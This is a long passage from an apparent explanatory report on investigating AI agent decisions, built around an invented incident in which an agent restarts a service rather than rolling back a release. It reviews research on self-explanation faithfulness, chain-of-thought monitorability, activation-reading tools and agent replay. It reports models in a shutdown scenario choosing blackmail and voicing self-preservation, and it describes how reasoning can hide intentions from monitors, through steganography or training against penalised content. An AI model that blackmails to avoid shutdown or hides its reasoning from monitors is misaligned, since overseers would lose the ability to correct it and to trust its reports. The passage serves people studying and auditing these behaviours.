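Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models to make simple judgements, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and to explain them. Other models then predicted what the first model would say about a similar case, such as a patient of a different age, with and without its explanation. The measure was the share of possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

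gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 30%. The gains ranged from 11% to 37%. Models' own explanations were also more useful than those of other models that had given the same answer, even stronger ones. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of self-knowledge.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were bad enough to mislead every predictor. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car carry on and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, and explained that it preferred not to intervene. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, so an investigator who had accepted the explanation would have recorded the wrong trade-off.

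Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, came closer to questioning a worker afterwards. They collected odd behaviour from ordinary conversations and edited the prompts to find its causes. For example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They then showed models their own transcripts and asked whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if the rate at which it occurred moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the rate moved by 15 or less.

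Training on such questions improved models substantially, and they then predicted their own behaviour about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, could from the transcript alone. To test whether models have special access to their own behaviour, Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models on the same data about themselves and about each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model did. When models were trained to give open-ended explanations, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they included confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

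The two studies may not conflict. Mayne and colleagues compared a model with outsiders that had not studied it, while Karvonen and colleagues gave the outsider the same training data. If the model's advantage disappears once an outsider has learned its habits, that advantage could come from knowing those habits rather than from access to the particular decision. Mayne and colleagues also varied whether the explanation came before or after the answer, so some of their explanations were not given afterwards.

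In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence of a link between how a model acts and how it explains its actions. They trained a model to say how its answer would change without a certain cue, such as a hint in a multiple-choice question. The training data described the model's behaviour before this training. Training changed that behaviour slightly, so some of the descriptions became wrong. In those cases, the model's explanations matched its new behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals, although it had been trained to describe its old behaviour.

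Guo and colleagues then copied internal activity from one question to another and measured the effect on the answer and on the explanation. The two effects correlated at 0.89, which suggests that the model used much of the same computation for both. In a model trained without a constraint to keep its behaviour stable, the correlation was 0.53 and the explanations fitted the old behaviour better. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes such shared computation as a general test of introspection, because the test does not require anyone to interpret the report.

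These results show that training can tie a model's explanations to its behaviour, at least on narrow questions, but they are not evidence that an ordinary agent can list what it considered during a long run. Most of the experiments involve single answers, and only about 9% of the prompts in the main collection that Karvonen and colleagues used came from agents' work.

### Questions worth putting to a model

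The interview questions differ in how much self-knowledge they require and in whether anyone can check the answers. The table adapts several of the questions to the restart.

| Question to the agent | What its answer can provide | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| What else could someone have done at 02:14:20? | Candidates for the feasible set | Check permissions and the state of the system |
| Which items in the status report mattered most? | A guess about what influenced the choice | Remove those items and generate the next action again |
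| What change to the report would have led you to roll back? | A guess about what would reverse the choice | Make the change and generate the next action again |
| Why did you restart the service? | A possible explanation | Derive a prediction from it and test that |
| Did you consider a rollback? | Weak evidence about the consideration set | Look for a mention of it before the restart |

The model can answer the first question from the trace and its general knowledge of computer systems, without any self-knowledge. Its answer is as useful as a suggestion from a colleague, and another model could answer equally well.

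*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes how to check the next two kinds of explanation. If a model names the words that mattered, researchers delete them and see whether its answer changes. If it proposes an edit that it says would reverse its answer, they give it the edited text and see whether the answer reverses. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models were better at proposing such edits, with each doubling in size adding about 12 percentage points to the success rate.

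The engineer can run these checks on the stored conversation by editing the status report and generating only the next action, without touching the shop's systems. One attempt is not enough because the action depends partly on chance. Karvonen and colleagues generated 30 responses for each version of a prompt, and a complete investigation of one behaviour cost about $1 to $2.

If the engineer can run the test anyway, the model's prediction adds little. Its answers are most useful for choosing what to test, since the engineer could edit the status report and log in countless ways. If the agent says it restarted because rollbacks are slow, the engineer can begin by testing whether it would choose a faster rollback.

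There is no comparable test for the answer to "Did you consider a rollback?", because changing the inputs shows what the agent tends to do, not what it considered on one occasion. The engineer can still get a more informative answer by asking open questions before any that name an option, as in the critical decision method. The engineer can also cut the conversation off just after the call to `restart_service` and ask there, so that the model, unlike a fire officer interviewed after a fire, answers without knowing how its action turned out.

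Two comparisons would help show where the agent's answer came from. In a separate copy of the conversation, the engineer could ask whether the agent had considered switching to a standby server, which the shop does not have and the trace never mentions. If the agent says it had, it is probably just agreeing with the question. The engineer could also give the trace to a different model and ask what the agent probably considered. If both models give the same answer for the same reasons, an outsider could have worked out the agent's whole account from the trace.

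## Do a model's written reasoning and internal activity show the options it weighed?

Most current models write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or call a tool, and many write more between tool calls. This text looks more like the missing record of options than anything else in a run. When an engineer questions an agent the next morning, the agent may make up its account on the spot, but reasoning it wrote before calling `restart_service` can't have been invented afterward.

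Providers encourage that view. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, Claude tries approaches, checks intermediate results and "abandons paths that do not hold up". OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models lists inspecting alternatives as one thing reasoning helps a model do. In the restart example, the agent might have written that release 4.12 went out at 01:32, that a rollback would take ten minutes and undo an urgent price correction, and that it would restart the service first. The engineer would then have a rejected option and a reason for rejecting it, both recorded before the restart.

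A language model writes one token at a time and calculates each token from all the text so far, so its written reasoning becomes part of the input to the tool call. A rollback mentioned there can therefore affect what the model does next. But the calculation behind each token runs through dozens of layers, and the model can settle a question there without writing about it. It can also write about an option when the calculation already favours another.

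### What operators receive

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all withhold the full text of their models' reasoning from ordinary customers. The table draws on Anthropic's and OpenAI's guides as of November 2026, Google's *Gemini thinking*, which predates Gemini 4, and OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*.

| Model | Returned by default | Returned on request |
|---|---|---|
| Recent Claude models | An empty text field and an encrypted copy of the reasoning | A summary written by a different model |
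| OpenAI's hosted models | A count of reasoning tokens, and an encrypted copy if OpenAI is not storing the conversation | A summary |
| Gemini 3 and 2.5 | An encrypted "signature" | A summary, which may be empty |
| gpt-oss, which operators run themselves | The full text | – |

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, give two reasons for withholding raw reasoning: competitors could train their own models on it, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Several developers, however, shared raw reasoning with the evaluation group METR for a pilot risk assessment, and AWS, in *Extended thinking*, told customers using the older Claude 4 models to ask their account team for the full output.

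An operator who logs everything a recent Claude model returns with default settings will therefore store an empty field and a long string that only Anthropic can decrypt. Switching summaries on helps, but a summary is meant to preserve the key ideas, so it may omit a rollback that the model dismissed in one sentence out of several hundred. Several Claude models can also write short progress updates between tool calls. These describe what the model has just found and what it will do next, so they are more likely to mention the restart than the rollback. Asking the model to include its internal reasoning in its ordinary reply may not work either, because some Claude models can refuse such requests.

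The encrypted copies also complicate the tests in which an engineer edits the status report and regenerates the next action. On Anthropic's newest models, changing an earlier message invalidates all the reasoning that follows it, and the request may fail. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says this restriction is meant to protect against distillation, which is training another model on Claude's output. From GPT-6.2 onwards, OpenAI removes the reasoning that follows an edit. The engineer can discard the later reasoning and let the model continue from the edited report, but this may no longer test the decision the agent faced at 02:14:20.

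Even operators who run an open model can lose its written reasoning by accident. With gpt-oss, the software is supposed to drop earlier reasoning from the conversation once the model has given a final answer and a new turn begins. A logging program has to save the reasoning as the model produces it, because the latest version of the conversation may no longer include it.

### Options weighed but not written

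Even if the engineer has the full text and it does not mention a rollback, the model may have weighed one. Researchers call reasoning faithful to the extent that the written steps correspond to the process that produced the answer (*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, 2025). Nobody can observe that process directly, so most tests look for inconsistencies in behaviour.

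In the best-known tests, researchers add something to the prompt that could influence the model's answer, then check whether its written reasoning mentions it. In "Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A for new questions and justified it on other grounds. Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on reasoning models in "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (2025). They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

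Those models are now old, and the percentages do not apply to rejected options. Chen and colleagues could measure omissions because they had planted the hint and could show that it changed the answer. In ordinary use, no one plants the options an agent considers, so no one knows what share of them it leaves out of its written reasoning.

A model's written reasoning probably shows more of the options it weighed when the choice is hard. "When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors" (Emmons et al., 2025) distinguishes tasks that a model can do without writing out its reasoning from tasks that are too hard for that. On the hard tasks, the model has to write its intermediate steps and has trouble hiding them from a reader. An agent planning a database migration may have to write out the alternatives to compare them, but a capable model could make a small, familiar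 decision, such as choosing a restart over a rollback, without writing any reasoning.

Models can complete a growing number of tasks without writing out their reasoning. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in December that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much more capable than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way (Lindsey, 2026, in *Interpretability team priorities update*). Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI found a "greatly expanded" set of tasks that GPT-6 Astra can complete with no written reasoning. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI built part of that model as a "looped transformer", an architecture that leaves some reasoning steps out of the text. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this.

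Training can also remove options from a model's written reasoning. Davies and Bearman warn that if developers penalise particular content in the reasoning, a model may learn to hide an intention instead of dropping it. The reasoning of an agent trained this way could omit the forbidden actions that an investigator most wants to know about.

### How well monitors can use the text

An incomplete record can still be useful. "Monitorability" is how well a reader, usually another model, can tell from a model's reasoning what the model is doing and why. It differs from faithfulness. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier work in which models appeared faithful but were hard to monitor because their reasoning omitted key factors.

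OpenAI published a set of 13 evaluations for this in December 2025, in *Monitoring Monitorability*. They are of three kinds. In the first, researchers change something in the model's situation, and the monitor has to work out from the reasoning whether the change affected the model's behaviour. The second uses tasks with a few known methods of solution, and the monitor has to identify the one the model used. In the third, the monitor has to detect a property of the output, such as flattery of the user. The score multiplies two rates:

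score = (share of positive cases detected) × (share of negative cases correctly cleared)

A monitor that detects 80% of the positive cases and clears 90% of the others scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0 because it clears none of the others. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. This is good evidence that the reasoning contains information about decisions that a record of tool calls lacks.

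The results for 2026 models are less encouraging. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored well below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on monitorability at most output lengths, according to the OpenAI system card quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. The monitor saw the reasoning and everything else in the run. A model that writes less gives a monitor less to read, but Astra scored lower even when it wrote as much as Sol.

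OpenAI adds that its concern about evasion comes largely from tests in which researchers told the model to avoid monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall. A gap in the restart agent's reasoning is therefore more likely to mean that the agent could decide without writing its reasoning out than that it was deliberately evading monitoring.

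The other developers' findings are mixed. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than past models but still found its reasoning legible and informative. Anthropic consistently finds some unfaithful reasoning in its audits, but less in the more powerful models. The developers use different tests, and none reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, so an operator cannot use the published figures to choose the model with the most reliable reasoning.

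Written reasoning can also be hard to read. When OpenAI reported on one case of misaligned agents, it printed "plain-language interpretations" beside the agents' own reasoning. An investigator who relies on such an interpretation is also trusting the interpreter's judgement about what the agent had in mind.

### Options written that played no part

Even if the text mentions the rollback, the model may have written about it after the choice was effectively settled. Davies and Bearman call this post-hoc rationalisation, one of three ways in which reasoning can be unfaithful. The second is scaffolding, where the model needs the extra computation that comes with writing more tokens, but the words do not reflect that computation. The third is steganography, where the exact wording carries information that an ordinary reader cannot see.

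Researchers plant hints to detect rationalisation. To detect scaffolding, they alter the reasoning and see whether performance falls as expected. To detect steganography, they paraphrase the reasoning. If performance falls even though the meaning is the same, this suggests that the original wording carried hidden information. *Lie to Me* describes an early set of such experiments on Claude models, in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it. How much the models depended on their reasoning varied with the task.

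All these tests look for a change in the answer, which makes them hard to apply to rejected options. An agent that considers a rollback and rejects it restarts the service, as it might have done without considering a rollback at all. If the engineer deletes the sentence about the rollback and the agent still chooses a restart, that proves little. Editing the reason for the rejection is more informative. If the agent wrote that a rollback takes ten minutes, the engineer can change "ten minutes" to "ten seconds" in the reasoning and generate the next action repeatedly. If the agent then chose rollbacks more often, that would suggest that the comparison mattered. The engineer can do this with an open model but not with Claude, because Anthropic requires customers to return the reasoning unmodified.

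In "Reasoning Theater" (2026), Boppana and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity while it was still reasoning. On easy questions that mostly required recall, the probes could often identify the answer long before the text revealed it, which means much of the later reasoning was for show. On harder questions, the answer the probes predicted changed as the model wrote. The model backtracked mostly in responses where the probes also registered a large shift. These results give some reason to trust a written change of mind, but less reason to trust a tidy list of alternatives when the choice was easy.

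A model's written reasoning understates the number of options it weighed when it leaves some out and overstates it when it includes options only for show, so the two errors need opposite corrections.

### A rhyme held in reserve

A model turns input into output by computing long lists of numbers called activations. If it weighs an option without writing about it, any evidence of that would have to be found in the activations. The clearest known case of an unchosen candidate in a model's activations comes from poetry.

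In "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" (2025), Lindsey and other Anthropic researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended with "grab it", and the model ended the second with "rabbit". It could have chosen the rhyme first and written towards it, or looked for one only when it reached the end of the line. The researchers broke the model's internal activity down into features, patterns that each correspond to a recognisable concept. Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second.

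The activity might have been only a by-product, so the researchers altered it. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature at that point, the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit". When they added a feature for "green" instead, it wrote a sensible line ending in "green", which did not rhyme. The earlier words of the line also changed to lead up to the new ending. The model had evidently been using the candidate word to plan the line.

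A trace leaves out alternatives like "habit", which was present before the act but left no sign in the output. But the result depended on favourable conditions. A rhyme narrows the candidates to a few single words, so the researchers had a good idea of what to look for. They also reported that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

An investigator with access to the agent's model could try something similar with the restart. Suppressing whatever represents "restart" might make the agent roll back the release. This would show that a rollback was the next most likely action, but it might have become an option only because of the suppression. The rhyme experiment gave stronger evidence because "habit" was already active before the suppression.

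Even if the concept of a rollback were active in the model before it acted, that could be because the model had processed the report, not because it had considered rolling back. The status report gave the time of a recent release, and a model trained on text about software will probably associate releases with rollbacks whether or not it is choosing between actions. Candidate rhymes are easier to interpret because they have only one obvious use.

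### Translating activity into text

Searching for features one at a time is slow, and in 2026 researchers turned increasingly to tools that describe activations in ordinary language. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced one of them in May. The method uses two copies of the model under study, as *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) explains. The first, the verbaliser, turns an activation *h* into a text *z*. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to rebuild the original numbers:

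h → z → ĥ, with training that makes ĥ as close as possible to h

If the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from the text, the text must have captured much of what was in the activation. Like an open question in an interview, this tool doesn't require the investigator to name an option in advance. It can bring out content that the model never wrote. In *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, Dubach reports that the readings suggested Claude had registered that it was being tested in 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations.

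The training rewards text that helps the reconstructor, whether or not the text is true. *From Correlation to Cause* notes that the explanations include verifiably false claims about the model's input, and that further training does not make these claims less frequent. Researchers can catch those errors because they have the input. If the verbaliser generated the claim that the restart agent was thinking of reverting release 4.12, the engineer would have nothing to check it against. The verbaliser is a copy of the same model, so it could supply that detail from general knowledge of software incidents.

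An activation oracle lets the engineer ask about the model's activations more directly. It is a version of the model further trained to answer questions about activations inserted into its prompt. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes oracles that accept a single activation or a long series from any layer. The engineer could insert the activations from just before the restart and ask whether the model was considering a rollback. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) lists the kinds of questions used in training, all of which have known answers: what a hidden instruction contained, yes-or-no classifications, and which words came before or after the activation. Nobody has known answers about what a model considered, so the engineer would be asking a kind of question that the oracle was not trained on.

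An oracle can also miss a concept that is present in an activation. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes a concept's presence from the oracle's ability to put it into words, and examines oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. The oracle might answer "no" about the rollback because of such a blind spot. A leading question might also prompt it to answer "yes", which the engineer could test by asking about a standby server as well, since the shop does not have one.

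According to Lindsey, by December 2026 Anthropic was running production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, although its interpretability team did not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team had also moved away from trying to explain models completely, which had proved difficult. One reason Lindsey gives for the new priorities is that incident investigations "often hinge on what a model was 'thinking' when it acted".

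These tools need to be more accurate for an investigation than for monitoring. A monitor that is wrong fairly often can still be useful, because it reads many transcripts and people can check the ones it flags. The engineer is examining only one decision in one run. Readings from neighbouring tokens or a second tool can help, but they may repeat the same mistake if it comes from the model's general knowledge about releases.

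### What to conclude about one decision, and what to store

For the restart, the value of each source depends on whether the rollback turns up in it.

| Source | If the rollback appears | If it does not appear |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning from before the restart | Good evidence that the model had the option in view, weaker evidence that the stated reason decided the matter | Weak evidence that it was not considered |
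| Provider's summary | Fair evidence that the full text mentions it | Almost no evidence |
| Features, with an intervention | Good evidence of a live candidate if it was active beforehand and the intervention brings it out | Weak evidence, since it may be active at another point |
| Activity translated into text | A lead to test by other means | Almost no evidence |

The full reasoning also takes the least space to store of these sources. According to OpenAI's guide, a model may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem. At roughly four bytes per token, 20,000 tokens take up 80 kilobytes, less than a typical photograph.

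Activations take up far more storage than text. Llama 3-70B, an open model, has 80 layers, and each produces 8,192 numbers for every token. At two bytes per number, one layer requires about 16 kilobytes per token. For a run of 100,000 tokens, the text takes up about 0.4 megabytes, the activations from one layer 1.6 gigabytes, and those from all the layers 131 gigabytes. Keeping one layer for only the 50 tokens before each of 40 tool calls would require 33 megabytes, but it would mean deciding in advance where the interesting moments will be.

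An operator who runs an open model can avoid most of the cost of storing activations by keeping the complete text, including the reasoning, and the exact version of the model. Reprocessing the text with that model recreates very nearly the same activations, so an engineer can examine any layer at any point in the text months later.

With a hosted model, only the provider can do this. The operator can still keep the encrypted copy of the reasoning, which may be the only version left once the provider has deleted its logs. Google Cloud advises customers to store these encrypted strings whole, because they get longer with more reasoning and a request containing a shortened or damaged one will fail. The string can help an investigator only if the provider is willing to decrypt it.

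## Can re-running an agent show what else it might have done?

An investigator can put an AI agent back in almost exactly the same situation with no memory of what happened next, which nobody can do with a fire officer. If the same model receives the same text, it calculates its next action as it did the first time. The investigator can repeat this a hundred times, and because chance affects each token the model writes, the results may include actions that the trace doesn't contain.

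A full re-run has six steps. In the restart example, the engineer would:

1. restore the environment, by setting up a copy of the shop's systems as they were at 02:14:20
2. restore the context, by giving the model everything it had received by then and nothing later
3. sample the next action many times
4. group the results, so that two differently worded calls to restart checkout count as one option
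5. continue several runs from each group until they end
6. compare how the groups turned out.

Steps 2 to 4 are resampling, which needs only the stored text and access to the model. Adding the other steps makes it a replay, which needs a working copy of everything the agent could affect.

Suppose that in 100 samples the agent restarts the service 84 times, reads the release notes 9 times, rolls back the release 6 times and alerts a person once (the whole example is invented). The engineer has three alternatives to the restart, all from the agent. Grouping them takes judgement because reading the release notes may lead to a rollback, and the engineer can find out whether it does only by continuing those nine runs.

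### Returning to the same point

*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that restores an agent's environment, which consists of files, running programs and data held by remote services. Most existing tools cover only some of these. Rewinding a conversation doesn't undo a database update, and restoring files doesn't restore the programs that were using them. According to *DeltaBox* (2026), the coding agents SWE-agent and OpenHands reset the code with Git, a version-control tool, and so lose the running program. *SPROUT* (2026) avoids this problem by forbidding background programs, so everything that lasts from one turn to the next is on disk. It then saves the disk and the matching conversation after every turn. In *RippleCP* (2026), a coding agent's saved state typically took up only 10 megabytes and took about 7 seconds to restore, but it left out running programs.

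Remote services are harder to restore because their owners may offer no way to save their state. Planarian stores the old values before each database change so that it can later undo the changes, latest first. It blocks any request it can't reverse. This can return a service to one earlier state, but it can't give each of ten branches its own version unless the service supports branching, as some databases do. Planarian is designed to help agents recover from mistakes, so after going back it gives the model the results of earlier attempts. An investigator would have to leave those results out because they would let the model choose with hindsight.

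Some events can't be reversed. An agent cannot unsend an email, and at 02:14 real customers were trying to pay. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) presents a method for tracing a failure to a step in the run, but doesn't cover tools with real side effects. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead restores a run from its log. Its tool, SymTrace, restarts the agents and answers each call with the stored result until it reaches a chosen point. After that, calls go to the live services again, which may no longer respond as they did. In one replay, Wikipedia rejected a request that it had answered in the original run.

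Re-running conversations raises a similar difficulty. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) edited a model's earlier replies and re-ran the conversations with the users' recorded messages. Those messages stayed the same whatever the model now wrote.

The model can also change. Canale and Soulis (2026) point out in *ReplayRCA* that models served over the internet change over time, whereas researchers can keep using an exact version of an open model. If the provider has retired the version that restarted the service, re-running the agent can show the engineer only what a newer version would do.

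Even the right version of the model may not produce the same run twice. Temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each token, and at 0 the model should always pick the most likely one. Shah explains that hosted models still vary at 0 because rounding errors depend on how many requests the server processes together. A model run locally, with one request at a time and a fixed random seed, repeated its runs exactly. Luan and colleagues studied 536 failed runs by teams of agents, all at temperature 0. Restarting the task reproduced the same failure 68% of the time. Replaying the run with SymTrace reproduced it 81% of the time, although most replays reused only two or three recorded steps.

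The engineer should therefore first replay the run without changing anything. *RESCUE* (2026), which applies replay to robots, requires a restored state to reproduce the original run before researchers rely on it. In the example, a restart in 84 of 100 samples suggests that the copy is close enough to the original. If only two samples contained a restart, either the agent did something unusual that night or the copy differs from the original in a way that matters.

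### How many samples are enough?

If an option has probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent samples all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For an option with a 2% chance and 100 samples, that is

0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

so the option will be absent about 13% of the time. The engineer would need 149 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. And if none of 100 samples contains a rollback, its probability could still be as high as 3%, which for an agent that handles a thousand such alerts a year would mean 30 rollbacks.

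Sampling settings can also hide rare options. Suppose a single token decides between a restart, at 98%, and a rollback, at 2%. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 reduces the rollback's probability to about 0.4%. Another common setting, top-p, limits the model to the most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a set threshold. With top-p at 0.95, the restart reaches the threshold alone, so a rollback would never appear, however many samples were drawn.

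To estimate how often the agent would roll back, the engineer should keep the settings of the original run. Looser settings are better for listing options, but they may produce some that the agent would never take in service. Larger samples don't reveal an option that the model never generates, so finding one requires other methods.

### Which parts of the reasoning affect the choice?

If an agent writes out its reasoning, the engineer can also resample from the middle of the text. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to test whether the reasons a model states affect what it does.

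The researchers used an existing test in which a company plans to wipe an AI assistant at 5 p.m., and the assistant finds emails revealing that the executive in charge is having an affair. For each of four open models, they collected 20 reasoning texts that led to blackmail and generated 100 continuations from each sentence. Another model sorted the responses into six courses of action: accepting the shutdown, arguing against it on professional grounds, deception, whistleblowing, veiled threats and explicit blackmail. This shows how likely each course was at each point in the text, which is close to the list of alternatives that a trace lacks.

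To measure a sentence's effect, they compared the outcomes when the model wrote that sentence with the outcomes when it wrote something different in its place:

importance(S) = D(outcomes without S ‖ outcomes with S)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they move apart.

Removing a sentence once is often not enough, because the model may write the same idea again later. Macar and colleagues therefore measured each sentence's resilience, which is the number of rounds of resampling its content survives. They resampled from the sentence and found the sentence in the new text that was closest in meaning. If the match was close enough, they resampled again from that sentence. They then recalculated importance using only continuations in which the idea never came back.

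Statements of self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had the lowest resilience, lasting about one to four rounds. Removing them changed the outcomes by only 0.001 to 0.003, roughly the same as moving the chance of blackmail from 50% to between 52% and 54%. Statements of a plan had a larger effect. An investigator who accepted the models' stated motive would probably have misdescribed the choice. Macar and colleagues do not rule out such a motive, since it could affect behaviour without appearing in the text.

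The result about plans is less secure than the one about statements about survival. If no later sentence resembles "threaten to expose the affair", the model has probably settled on something else, so keeping only those continuations almost guarantees a different outcome. The survival statements showed almost no effect even under the same selection.

Macar and colleagues also inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, for example by expressing doubt or an ethical concern. Handwritten sentences, and sentences from other models or other contexts, mostly had little effect on the outcome. Sentences that the model itself had generated at that point in other samples had larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail. The models carried on without visibly reacting after 24.5% of the handwritten sentences, compared with 11.4% of their own.

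An engineer who types "I could also roll back the release" into the agent's reasoning and sees no change could wrongly conclude that thinking of a rollback would have made no difference. A better test is to generate many continuations, keep those in which the model mentions a rollback unprompted, and continue each of those multiple times. The main drawback is the amount of computation. At 100 continuations per sentence, a reasoning text of 50 sentences requires 5,000 continuations.

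### Replacing an action, with a placebo for comparison

Canale and Soulis replaced whole actions. They built a simulated back office for an online retailer, in which small models handled refunds, product recalls and damaged stock. A second model, told that a run had failed, read the run and chose one step and one action to replace it. The software restored the environment to the moment before that step and carried out the replacement. The original agent then continued alone. They repeated this five times for each proposal.

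Some of those continuations would have succeeded anyway, simply because the agent had a second chance. To allow for this, Canale and Soulis used a placebo: they replayed the agent's original action at the same step, in the same way, with five new continuations. The score, which they call causal repair, is

ρ(t, a′) = average of Y(t, a′) − average of Y(t, aₜ)

where *t* is the step, a′ the replacement, aₜ the original action, and *Y* is 1 if a continuation succeeds and 0 if it fails. They report the difference in percentage points.

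The placebo makes a large difference. When Canale and Soulis picked steps at random and replayed the agent's own actions, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded without any correction. After subtracting the placebo, the score was −0.6 points.

In one failed run, an agent handling compensation for late deliveries sent an incomplete email to the customer. The models disagreed about what to change:

| Proposed change | Successes after the change | Successes after the placebo | Causal repair |
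|---|---|---|---|
| Step 34: look up an order (Claude Fable 5.1) | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Step 42: pay a larger refund (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |
| Step 43: send a different email (Grok 4.7) | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |

The larger refund made things worse, and the placebo made this easier to see. But with only five continuations each, the difference between the placebos at steps 42 and 43 could easily be chance.

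Across 62 failures, Grok 4.7 had the highest average repair of the 13 models, at +51.3 points, but no difference between any two models was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. For five of the failures, no model produced a repair. Some failures combine several independent mistakes, which a single action may not be able to correct.

Canale and Soulis selected the 62 failures from 78 runs on tasks that the agent had failed in at least two of three attempts. They kept a run only if replaying the agent's own action, at the first step that could not be undone, led to success at most once in five tries. This makes repairs easier to measure but excludes one-off failures, which real incidents may well be.

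A successful repair is good evidence that the replacement was in the feasible set and would have improved the agent's chances, but it isn't evidence about the consideration set, because the replacement came from another model that had information that the run had failed.

An effective repair may not correct the original cause either. Canale and Soulis describe an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. Making it read the policy would repair the run, and so would making it pay the right amount at step 40. The score gives credit for both repairs, although only the first corrects the original mistake.

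### Drawing a step again, or correcting it

Shah's method keeps a run unchanged up to a given step, then repeatedly has the same model choose that step again and continue from there. If failure becomes much less common, the outcome depended on what the agent happened to do at that step. Nobody has to propose a better action. The alternatives all come from the agent, so the method comes closer to showing what else the agent might have done.

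Resampling an early step also resamples every later step, so an unimportant early step can appear to matter. Shah therefore looks for the last step at which resampling still makes a statistically reliable difference, after which the agent is committed to the outcome.

Some failures require two mistakes. In one of Shah's tests, a run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30% of the time when the model draws it again. Redrawing both steps reduces the failure rate from 100% to 9%, a fall of 91 points. Redrawing only one reduces it to 30%, a fall of 70 points, so adding the two steps' separate effects gives 140 points, more than the total. Shah instead uses Shapley values, which average a step's contribution over every possible combination of the other steps. They split the 91 points equally, giving 45.5 to each step, and Shah's program estimated 44 and 45. These tests used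 small artificial systems with known answers, so they show that the calculation works, but not that it finds the right step in a real agent's run.

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) instead has a model propose three corrected versions of each step in a failed run. A step counts as responsible for the failure if any of the three turns the run into a success. The corrections repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%) across arithmetic, programming and two kinds of web research.

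CausalFlow doesn't compare its corrections with a placebo. Suppose an agent would succeed in 20% of second attempts regardless of what was changed. At least one of three attempts would then succeed 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of the time, so about half of the steps would appear responsible even if the corrections were useless. At the 27.7% success rate that Canale and Soulis found for random steps, the figure would be 62%.

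In the web research tasks, Bonagiri and colleagues had a model predict whether each correction would work instead of re-running the agent. The prompts for the corrections also included the right answer, and leaving it out lowered scores by 21 percentage points on one benchmark and 6 on the other. The corrections may be useful as training examples, but they are weaker evidence of what caused a failure than a replay with a placebo.

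Even real replays can give inconsistent answers when several agents work together. Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Broke the System?* that changing one step often changes later prompts, tool results and how the agents coordinate, so the step that appears decisive can differ from one replay to the next.

### What the samples reveal about the original run

If 6 of 100 samples roll back the release, the engineer can conclude that the agent, starting from that point, would do so between about 3% and 12% of the time. This is a disposition, a tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions, and the agent had it at 02:14:20 whatever its reasoning contained that night. Considering an option is an event in a particular run, so the samples don't establish that the agent considered a rollback in the original run. Similarly, a fire officer who would think of a harness at one rescue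 in ten did not necessarily think of it at this one.

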